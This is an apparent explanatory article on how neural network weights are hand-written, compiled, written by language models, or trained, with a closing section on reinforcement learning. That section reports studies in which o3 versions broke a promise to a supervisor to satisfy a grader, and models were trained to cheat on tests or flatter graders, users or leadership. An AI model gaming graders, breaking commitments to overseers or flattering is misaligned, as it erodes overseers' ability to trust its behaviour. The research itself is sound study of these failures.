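W3 = [[1, -1, 0,  0],   # right: 1 if d is at least 1
      [0,  0, 1, -1],   # left: 1 if d is at most -1
      [0,  0, 0,  0]]   # stay: always 0.5
b3 = [0, 0, 0.5]
```

If the ball is in column 7 with five rows left to fall and the paddle is in column 4, the first layer computes 12, 3 and 4. Then d is 12 − 6 − 4 = 2, and the second layer computes 2, 1, 0 and 0. The outputs are 1 for right, 0 for left and 0.5 for staying. The paddle makes the move with the highest output, so it moves right.

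A comment can explain each of the 43 parameters, including the 18 that are zero because the strategy doesn't need those connections. Adapting the network to a board with twelve columns only requires changing the −9 to −11. An engineer can therefore edit this network almost as easily as a program.

### The universal approximation theorem

Subtracting one switch from another gives a bump, which is on only within a range. One bump is enough for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells. A cell will be alive at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is alive now and has exactly two. If each live neighbour counts as 2 and the cell itself counts as 1 when alive, the total s is 5, 6 or 7 in exactly these cases, so the rule is switch(s ≥ 5) − switch(s ≥ 8). Computing this takes four ReLU units, and a convolutional layer can apply the same four to every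 cell.

Bumps can also approximate a curve. The designer divides the range of the input into short intervals, puts a bump over each one and sets its output weight to the height of the curve there. The sum is a staircase that follows the curve, and narrower bumps make it follow more closely. For the curve x² between 0 and 1, ten bumps leave an error of up to about 0.1. ReLU units do better when they draw slopes instead of steps. The sum

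0.1·relu(x) + 0.2·relu(x − 0.1) + 0.2·relu(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·relu(x − 0.9)

also has ten units. It joins eleven points on the curve with straight lines and is never wrong by more than 0.0025.

With two inputs, each bump becomes a tower over a small square, and with three, over a small cube. Some units detect whether each input is within its range, and a unit in a second hidden layer turns on when all the inputs are, like an AND. In 1989 George Cybenko proved the universal approximation theorem, which says that just one hidden layer of sigmoid units, if it has enough of them, can approximate any continuous function on inputs between 0 and 1 as closely as desired.

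The theorem doesn't give the number of units needed. With ten intervals for each input, two inputs need 100 towers and three need 1,000. A 28 by 28 pixel image would need 10^784 towers, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Many functions need far fewer units than this construction uses, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming*, Garrido Merchán (2026) stresses that such results show only that suitable weights exist, not how to find them. To set the height of each tower, the designer must already know the right answer for every small region of the input, and nobody has such a list for photographs of cats. Training doesn't always find weights that exist, either. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) cites work by Springer and Kenyon showing that a minimal convolutional network can run the Game of Life exactly,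 but networks of that size rarely learn to do so.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Working out weights on paper soon becomes tedious, but software can do it once somebody has written the function as a program. In 1994, a system called KBANN turned sets of logical rules into the connections and starting weights of a network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute.

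RASP has two kinds of instruction, which correspond to the two kinds of layer in a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position of a text separately, as an ordinary hidden layer does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as attention does. The following program computes, for each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
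prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second makes a yes-or-no table that lets each position read from itself and earlier positions. The third averages the values of `is_x` over the positions the table allows, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr turns the program into weights in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph. The letters lead to `is_x`, and `is_x` and the position numbers lead to `frac_prevs`.
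2. It lists the values that each variable can take. There are finitely many, because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. `is_x` is 0 or 1, and for texts of up to three letters `frac_prevs` is 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. `is_x` becomes a small hidden layer that works as a lookup table. The other two lines become one attention head, in which `select` determines the weights that choose where to read and `aggregate` those that determine what to copy.
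4. It assigns the parts to layers. A transformer alternates attention and hidden layers, beginning with attention. The attention head needs the result of `is_x`, so `is_x` goes into the first hidden layer and the head into the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the second hidden layer have nothing to do.
5. It reserves space for every variable in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer at each position. This program needs 14 numbers: 12 for the input, including a constant 1 that supplies the biases, and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.
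6. It fills in the weight matrices and sets the number and size of the layers to match.

Attention can compute the average because it gives positions with equal scores equal proportions. The conversion from scores to proportions is exponential, so a position whose score is 100 lower than another's gets practically nothing. Large weights can therefore also make attention behave like a switch.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools, methods for explaining what goes on inside a network. Nobody knows the full program of a trained network, so explanations of it are hard to check. With a compiled network, a researcher can compare the explanation with the source code. Lindner and colleagues call explaining a compiled network correctly a minimum bar for a tool, because compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. They also doubt that anyone will ever compile a full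 language model this way.

They also tried to make the networks more compact by keeping the compiled weights fixed and using gradient descent only to learn how to compress the list of numbers at each position. For the program above, six numbers worked as well as 14. A compiled sorting program remained almost perfectly accurate after similar treatment, but it no longer worked as written. The original marked each item's target position by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version stored the position as a single number. Even this limited training made the source code an unreliable guide to the network. Some researchers now prefer more realistic test cases, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) translates Tracr's output into transformers whose weights have the same distribution as trained ones.

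More recent compilers fit much larger programs into a transformer. According to Chawla and Dhiman, Qwenputer gave the language model Qwen3.5-4B extra layers that work as a 32-bit processor. An extended version, QwenPU, can run a tiny story-writing language model as an ordinary C program, but the host model has to process about 25,000 tokens per character of the story. Chawla and Dhiman's own system trains a story writer from the start with small whole-number weights and on/off units, then compiles it directly into the added layers, using the two-unit switch, so that each character takes one token. The restrictions on weights and units make this story writer worse at predicting text, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 for the one that QwenPU runs.

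### Networks written by language models

Tracr can only translate a program already written in RASP. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model can start from the rules of a game and set the network's weights itself. The paper called this practice weight-space programming, a term that also covers reading and repairing existing networks.

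Their best-known example is a network with 20,486 weights that plays Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all the weights in a single reply, without being able to run code, train anything or watch the network play. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the network averaged 517.4 points over 1,000 games. A network that the MIT researchers had trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard method for learning from a game's score, averaged 25.3.

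The trained network was a weak baseline. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) mention another group's tuned PPO, which reached about 679 points on the same game, though perhaps under different conditions. In the other two games the MIT researchers tried, Astra's networks didn't beat the trained ones, scoring 53.2 against 55.2 in Asterix and 53.1 against 88.9 in Seaquest.

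Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, they invented two variants of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's networks for these variants averaged 515 on both. A network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either, so Astra must have worked from the new rules.

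The Breakout network they analysed resembles the hand-set paddle network above. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and the network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units work as switches. In a network trained with PPO, by contrast, nearly every weight is non-zero, and half are smaller than about 0.08.

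Maier pointed out that the original comparison lacked the most obvious alternative, the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues added it by giving each model the same prompt but asking for a Python program instead of weights. Every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released a few months before Astra, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and networks that scored only about 31. Opus 5 could already write a strategy for the game as code, so Astra's advance was the ability to translate a strategy into weights.

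Lehmann made the same comparison on 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. The language models received each game's source code, but not the levels used to test their players. When the models had to set the 57,289 parameters of a fixed network, the best of them solved 56 per cent of attempts, even after up to three rounds of corrections. The four strongest models solved 97 to 100 per cent with Python programs and 68 to 90 per cent with networks they designed themselves. In those networks, 93 per cent of the parameters were zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two, as one would expect of a program in network form.

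Part of the gap comes from the restrictions on a network, such as having no branches and only fixed-length loops. Lehmann also had the models write Python under similar restrictions. These programs solved 91 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the networks the models designed themselves. Putting the strategy into weights therefore lowers the success rate even when the program is subject to much the same limits.

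Lehmann found that training ruined the written weights instead of improving them, which removes one possible reason for writing them. The first PPO update to the fixed network removed most of its success, and so did random changes of the same size. Small weight changes usually make a trained network only slightly worse, but a hand-set switch can't tolerate them if its threshold is in exactly the right place and later layers rely on getting exactly 0 or 1. Some of the written networks even made different decisions when a graphics processor rounded their numbers more coarsely.

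Language models are best at setting weights when the task has a known, exact algorithm. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights of small transformers for 13 such tasks, including multiplication, sorting and putting dates into a standard format. It could revise each network dozens of times after seeing its accuracy, but could not train it. All 26 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy on 2,000 new examples.

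One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, A and B, with Euclid's method. Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference. Replacing the pair with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) therefore keeps the greatest common divisor and shrinks the numbers until one of them is zero. A block of three ReLU units can make the replacement, for example in this way:

r1 = relu(A − B), r2 = relu(B − A), r3 = relu(B)

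|A − B| = r1 + r2, min(A, B) = r3 − r2

Claude's network repeats one block of three ReLU units 1,000 times. Starting from (12, 18), the values become (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and then (6, 0), after which they stay the same.

For language tasks with no exact algorithm, the same model used rough rules. Its best network for judging whether a sentence is favourable has one unit for each of 1,515 word patterns, plus a rule that reverses favourable words after a "not". Networks like this did clearly better than always giving the most common answer on three of four language tasks, but not on the fourth, which was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

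Models vary in how well they can write weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set six weight-writing tasks and scored the results from 0 to 1. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.863, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.829, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.369. Researchers have also used written weights outside games. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes written weights that steer a real tractor.

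### Turning weights back into code

If a written network is a program in another notation, it should be possible to translate it back into code. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra. Both had the weights and the rules of the game. They could do arithmetic on the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python version in a few minutes.

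Both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried, and both averaged the same score, 502.9 points, over 1,000 games. The translations also showed that the strategy is limited, because the network ignores the bricks that the player is supposed to knock out.

The two models also translated much worse Breakout networks, including one that scored a single point, and their translations reproduced the networks' mistakes in every state tested. Translating a network seems to be no harder than writing one, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which can't write a good Breakout network, translated Astra's without an error.

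Specialised software can do the same for Tracr's output. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled a large number of RASP programs and trained a transformer to recover the source code from the weights. The trained transformer reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

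Mehta and colleagues used plain English instead of code. One copy of Claude described each finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh copy rebuilt it from the description alone. On the algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network was again 100 per cent accurate. Two hundred words can't specify thousands of unrelated numbers, so the weights must follow from a short plan. No one has shown that trained weights can be summarised so briefly, and this success with written networks isn't evidence that they can be.

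### Handwritten digits

A few rules are enough to play Breakout well, but nobody has a good set of rules for telling a handwritten 4 from a 9. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra for a digit classifier under the same conditions, with one reply, no tools and no images to look at. The network had the same design as the 26,506-parameter classifier described earlier.

Astra's networks recognised 55.7, 47.2 and 46.0 per cent of the test images in three attempts, an average of 49.6. They recognised most of the 0s and 1s, but only about a fifth of the 9s. A network of the same design reached 96.7 per cent after training on 60,000 images. Astra followed the same plan each time. Units in the first layer detected strokes, bars, the insides of loops and ink in certain regions, and the second layer compared these features with several hand-drawn versions of each digit.

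Guessing would score 10 per cent, so Astra's general knowledge of what digits look like helped. But a very simple method scored higher than the networks, at 82.0 per cent. It averages all the training images of each digit and gives a new image the label of the closest average.

This template method is itself a way of setting weights without gradient descent. Suppose it measures how far an image x is from an average image m by their squared distance, |x|² − 2m·x + |m|². The first term is the same for all ten digits, so the closest average is the one with the highest value of

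m·x − |m|²/2

This is the weighted sum of a single unit, with the average image as its weights and −|m|²/2 as its bias. Ten such units make a complete classifier, and the network Astra had to fill in has plenty of room for them. So some setting of that network's weights scores 82 per cent, and anyone with the images can find it by taking averages. Astra knew how to build a detector but had no measurements of how people write.

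### Fifty rounds of feedback

In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Lex Toumbourou (2026) describes giving a language model some of that information. Toumbourou asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network for recognising digits. Claude was not allowed to use fitting or regression, or to search for good values, but it had 50 attempts. After each one, it saw the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 training images, and a table showing how often the network had mistaken each digit for each other digit. On separate test images, the best networks from three runs scored 91.3, 88.3 and 91.2 per cent, about as well as a network after 50 steps of ordinary training.

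Feedback explains only part of the improvement over Astra. In the run that reached 91.3 per cent, Claude's first attempt, before any feedback, was already right on 71.5 per cent of the training images. Claude was also a different model from Astra, could write a program to generate the weights, and used a convolutional network, which suits images better.

Claude began with line detectors and hand-drawn templates, but at attempt 31 it rebuilt the classifier from what it had measured, which raised the test accuracy to 89 per cent. Toumbourou counts 22 of the 50 attempts as measurements. The table of mistakes is useful for measuring. For example, if a network's answer depends on a single detector, the table shows how often that detector responds to each digit.

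Whether this still counts as writing the weights depends on the definition. Garrido Merchán counts weights as written only if the writer never sees what the network does with any input. The writer may study a table of labelled data, because the data define the task, but may not test a network and then revise it. By this definition, Astra's 50 per cent network and Claude's first attempt are written, but Claude's 91 per cent network isn't. The template method would also qualify, since it takes its averages before the network runs.

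The definition separates procedures clearly, but it says little about where the knowledge in the weights comes from. For digits, that matters more.

| Source of the weights | Labelled images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, one reply | None | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, first attempt | None | 71.5% (training images) |
| Average image of each digit | Used directly | 82.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, after 50 rounds | Seen only through scores | 88.3–91.3% |
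| Gradient descent | Used directly | 96.7% |

Claude wrote the detectors from its own knowledge. Although it chose every change by reasoning, it fitted the final classifier to the labelled images, so calling the whole process writing would hide how much those images contributed.

Before deep learning, engineers likewise designed the features by hand and trained only the final step. In a 1998 paper that Toumbourou quotes, Yann LeCun and colleagues wrote that accuracy depended mostly on how good the designer's features were, and called designing them "a daunting task which, unfortunately, must be redone for each new problem". A language model can now do this work in an afternoon, but the features that Claude designed for digits would still be of little use for recognising faces.

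### Facts and word counts

Some tasks depend on knowledge that a language model can write down as sentences. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to build networks that answer multiple-choice science questions, with only ten labelled questions to learn from. When the models could choose the architecture, none chose a transformer. They wrote facts such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" and turned each one into a row of a large table of mostly zeros. A fixed procedure then finds the rows that best match the question and each possible answer.

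The best of these tables, by Claude Opus 5.5, got 54.4 per cent of the questions right, where guessing would get about 25. When Claude had to write its knowledge into a small transformer instead, the transformer scored 36.1 per cent. Removing one fact from a table changed only about one answer in the test of 3,530 questions. A weight in such a table can be judged by itself, which is rarely possible in a trained network. However, a language model with 752 million parameters, trained first on ordinary text and then on science questions, scored 82.1 per cent.

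Nobody could write down all the facts needed to predict text, but a program can count them. Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, used a program designed by a language model to count which words tend to follow which others, among other patterns, in 31.8 billion words and word fragments. The counts fill tables that make up 97 per cent of the finished model's stored data, and filling them takes no gradient descent. Like the average digits, these weights are computed from data with a simple formula. The tables reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 52.1 to 46.4, but only as an addition to a network whose 103 million parameters Kim set by gradient descent.

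## Setting the weights by training

People who train a network never write down a weight. To train the 26,506-parameter digit classifier, an engineer writes four things:

- the architecture, here two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and ten output units
- the examples, 60,000 images with their correct labels
- the loss, a formula for how wrong the outputs are
- the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment, the number of steps and the range of the random starting weights

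Training lowers the loss, a number that stands in for what people want from the network. To calculate it, engineers normally convert the ten outputs into probabilities and take the negative logarithm of the probability for the right digit. The loss is then 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. A count of mistakes wouldn't show which way to move a weight, because a slight change to one weight usually leaves every answer the same. Language models use the same logarithmic formula, with the actual next word as the right answer, so nobody has to label the text.

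The program that does this is short:

```
params = random_start()
for step in range(6000):
    images, labels = next_batch(100)
    outputs = forward(images, params)
    loss = average_loss(outputs, labels)
    slopes = backpropagate(loss, params)   # one per parameter
    params = params - 0.1 * slopes
```

### One step of gradient descent

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and no bias, and its output is w·x. Suppose that w starts at 1 and that the only example has x = 2 and a target of 3. A convenient loss is half the squared error:

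L = ½(wx − 3)²

The output is 2, so the loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as w increases:

dL/dw = (wx − 3)·x = (2 − 3)·2 = −2

The slope is negative, so increasing w lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a fraction called the step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1·(−2) = 1.2. The output rises to 2.4 and the loss falls to ½(2.4 − 3)² = 0.18. A second step gives w = 1.32 and a loss of about 0.065. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining difference between the output and the target of 3, so w approaches 1.5.

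A step size of 0.6 would send w past 1.5 to 2.2 and raise the loss to 0.98, and every further step would raise it further.

A second example with x = 1 and a target of 1 would need w = 1, while the first needs w = 1.5. Training on both settles at w = 1.4, which gives outputs of 2.8 and 1.4 instead of 3 and 1. In a larger network, other weights can reduce some of this error, but each weight still has to work for many examples at once.

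### Backpropagation

With more than one layer, a weight affects the loss only through the units that come after it. Backpropagation works out these indirect effects by starting at the output and going back one layer at a time. Take a network with one hidden unit, h = relu(w1·x) and y = w2·h, where x = 2, w1 = 1, w2 = 2 and the target is 3. The forward pass gives h = 2 and y = 4, so the loss is again 0.5. The backward pass has four steps:

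1. The output is too high by 1, so the slope of the loss with respect to y is 1.
2. The weight w2 multiplies h, so its slope is 1·h = 2.
3. The hidden unit affects y through w2, so the slope with respect to h is 1·w2 = 2.
4. The unit is active and w1 multiplies x, so the slope for w1 is 2·x = 4.

With a step size of 0.05, w1 becomes 0.8 and w2 becomes 1.9. The new output is 1.9 × 1.6 = 3.04, and the loss is 0.0008.

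In a network of any size, the slope for a weight is also the activation of the sending unit multiplied by an error signal at the receiving unit. A hidden unit's error signal is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. If ReLU has set the hidden unit to zero, its error signal is zero instead, so that training example doesn't change the weights leading into it.

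An engineer could also find the slopes by changing each weight slightly and running the network again, but the digit classifier would need 26,506 extra forward passes for every step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Over 6,000 steps, training makes up to 159 million adjustments, each made only to lower the loss on a hundred images.

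Backpropagation needs units whose output changes gradually. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. The starting weights also have to differ. If all 32 units in a hidden layer began with identical weights, they would receive identical adjustments and stay identical, so the layer would be no more useful than a single unit. Rumelhart and McClelland could start their past-tense network with every weight at zero only because it had no hidden layer.

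### Random labels

The training loop contains nothing about digits, so the difference between a digit classifier and a network that recognises frogs must come largely from the examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how much depends on the examples. They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck", and replaced every training picture's label with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the real and the random labels, using the same code, pictures and settings.

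| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after real labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

All six trained networks gave the dataset's label for at least 99.8 per cent of their training pictures. On new pictures, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing. The two Inception networks ran the same code and both scored 100 per cent in training, so the difference in how well they classified new pictures came only from their weights.

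The random labels hardly slowed training. Without adjusting any settings for the task, Zhang and colleagues trained a larger version of Inception to match 95.20 per cent of more than a million random labels across ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit labels for pictures of pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every one, but accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. A network can therefore learn the real pattern and memorise the random labels in the same set of weights.

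Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few parameters. For n examples with d inputs each, 2n + d are enough, in a network of the form

y = c1·relu(a·x − b1) + c2·relu(a·x − b2) + … + cn·relu(a·x − bn)

The vector a holds d weights that turn each picture into a single number, and almost any choice of these weights gives every picture a different number. The designer sorts the pictures by this number and sets the thresholds b so that the first picture activates only the first unit, the second picture the first two units, and so on. The value of c1 sets the answer for the first picture. With c1 fixed, c2 can correct the answer for the second picture without affecting the first, and the designer sets the remaining values of c in the same way. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 parameters could store any labelling of it. The small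 Inception network had sixteen times as many.

Training a network on random labels can affect how well it learns afterwards. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on pictures with random labels and then on new pictures. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second, because a network can learn regularities in the pictures whatever their labels are. Under other conditions it did harm, because the later layers had become too specialised.

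The result counted against the usual explanation of why trained networks work on new data, which is that their architecture can express only fairly simple functions, so a function that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by accident. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network restricted to simple functions would have failed to fit random labels. Standard measures against memorising, such as penalising large weights, don't explain the success on new data either, since they raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new pictures only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. The same architecture can implement a good classifier or a lookup table. Many weight settings fit the examples, and how well the network does on new pictures depends largely on which of them gradient descent reaches.

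### Equivalent weight files

Many different weight settings compute exactly the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. The best known is to reorder the units of a hidden layer and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them. A layer of 32 units has 32! possible orders, about 2.6 × 10^35. The digit classifier has two such layers, so reordering alone gives about 7 × 10^70 equivalent weight files for every function it can learn.

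Rescaling a ReLU unit, such as h2 in the XOR network, gives infinitely many more weight settings that compute the same function, because relu(c·z) = c·relu(z) for any positive c. Adding the same constant to all ten output biases of the digit classifier also leaves its probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the outputs.

Two weight files can therefore look completely different and behave identically, so comparing them number by number reveals little. Averaging them can produce a network that doesn't work. In the XOR network, the hidden units have biases of 0 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −2. Swapping the two units gives another perfect XOR network. Averaging the two networks gives both hidden units a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of −0.5, so the sum reaching the output unit is never positive and the output is always 0. Han and colleagues describe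 methods that reorder one network's units to match the other's, which often lets researchers merge two separately trained networks successfully.

### Same examples, different functions

Other choices matter a great deal, because networks that give the same outputs on the training examples can give different outputs on other inputs. Suppose a unit outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2 and has one training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example. Because the inputs are equal, the error has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount. It reaches (1, 1) if the weights start at (0, 0), and (3, −1) if they start at (2, −2). For a new input of (1, 0), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 3, and the training example gives no way to tell which is right.

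Starting the weights at zero leads training to the smallest weights that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent tends to do this in linear models generally, and suggested that something similar may help larger networks do well on new data. But this tendency comes from the training procedure, and the intended function may not have the smallest weights.

The same ambiguity arises whenever two features always occur together in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing network that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to run to the right. The paper also mentions a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

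McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much chance affects such outcomes. They took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and further trained 100 copies of it to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer.

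On new sentence pairs of the same kind, all 100 networks were between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent accurate. On average, any two networks gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on a shortcut. When the second sentence of an ordinary pair reuses the words of the first, the first usually implies the second, so a network can score well by checking for shared words. The shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

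An engineer who had trained only one of these networks and tested it in the usual way couldn't have known which kind it was. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in other conditions. D'Amour's team found examples in language, medical imaging and predictions of patients' health.

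Among the 100 networks, those that relied on shared words and those that relied on sentence structure occupy separate basins, according to a finding cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, and moving from one basin to another means passing through settings with higher loss. Gradient descent moves toward lower loss, so a network in one basin is unlikely to leave it with more training on the same data.

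Some of the variation between runs is only noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Because a test has a limited number of questions, some runs score better by chance. After allowing for this, the estimated standard deviation in real quality was only 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 for the larger. Picking the smaller network that did best on one test therefore gained almost nothing on another.

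These networks had fixed right answers to learn from. When training gives less guidance, chance can make the trained networks differ much more. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small language model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about the model itself, in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a mark from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and training made highly marked answers more likely. The original model always identifies itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba. Some of the trained versions claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and many of the versions that claimed feelings would say yes to almost any question. But all 60 runs started from the same weights, and they differed mainly by chance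 and in which of two wordings was used to request the mark.

### Training for reward

Zhong used reinforcement learning, which trains a network without showing it correct answers. The network produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another network or an ordinary program, such as one that tests computer code. According to Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), developers of language models now generally devote more computing to this stage than to the initial training to predict text. They use about a million different task environments, and the largest runs occupy more than 10,000 processors for weeks.

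A single weight is again enough to show the calculation. Suppose a network gives answer A with probability p = sigmoid(w) and answer B otherwise. With w = 0, p is 0.5. Suppose also that the network gives answer A and receives a reward of 1. A standard method then raises w by

step size × reward × (1 − p)

With a step size of 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of A to 0.62. The formula includes the reward but not the grader's reason for giving it, so an answer that scored well through a lucky guess or a flaw in the grader gets the same increase as one that deserved its score.

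Averaged over many answers, the push on w is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the rewards for A and B. For the same difference in reward, something the network does in 20 per cent of its answers gets a push 160 times as strong as something it does in 0.1 per cent. The starting network therefore strongly affects what reinforcement learning can produce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists the starting network as one of three things the method needs, along with a reward function and a set of prompts. In one experiment, the researchers prepared networks with different initial chances of producing a certain line of text, then rewarded them for producing it.

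*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolated the effect of the starting weights. The researchers took two versions of the language model OLMo 2, saved at different points in its earlier training, and trained both on exactly the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16 times, with 500 updates per run, and the two versions responded differently. The rewards were random, so they contained no information about which answers were good. Language models sometimes improve under such training anyway, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that the network learned the improvement from the reward.

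Reinforcement learning also creates a new form of underspecification. One network might do what its developers want, while another does whatever its grader rewards. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, the two networks give the same answers and earn the same scores, so training can't favour either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) calls the second pattern reward-seeking and proposes a way to measure it.

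The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages. In one copy's material, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite. The other copy's material swaps these preferences. If the two copies then behave differently in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model's behaviour depends on what the grader rewards. Stating the preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test.

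Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task turned out to require it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
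|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. If tested only under the honesty condition, a late version would have looked far more trustworthy than an early one, although its honesty depended much more on the grader. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, stayed about the same relative to one another. The size of the trend varied between tests.

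The researchers checked the measurement on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a set of short programming tasks, models trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each shifted most towards the party they had been trained to flatter.

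In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training, and that researchers have no special reason to expect it over the others.

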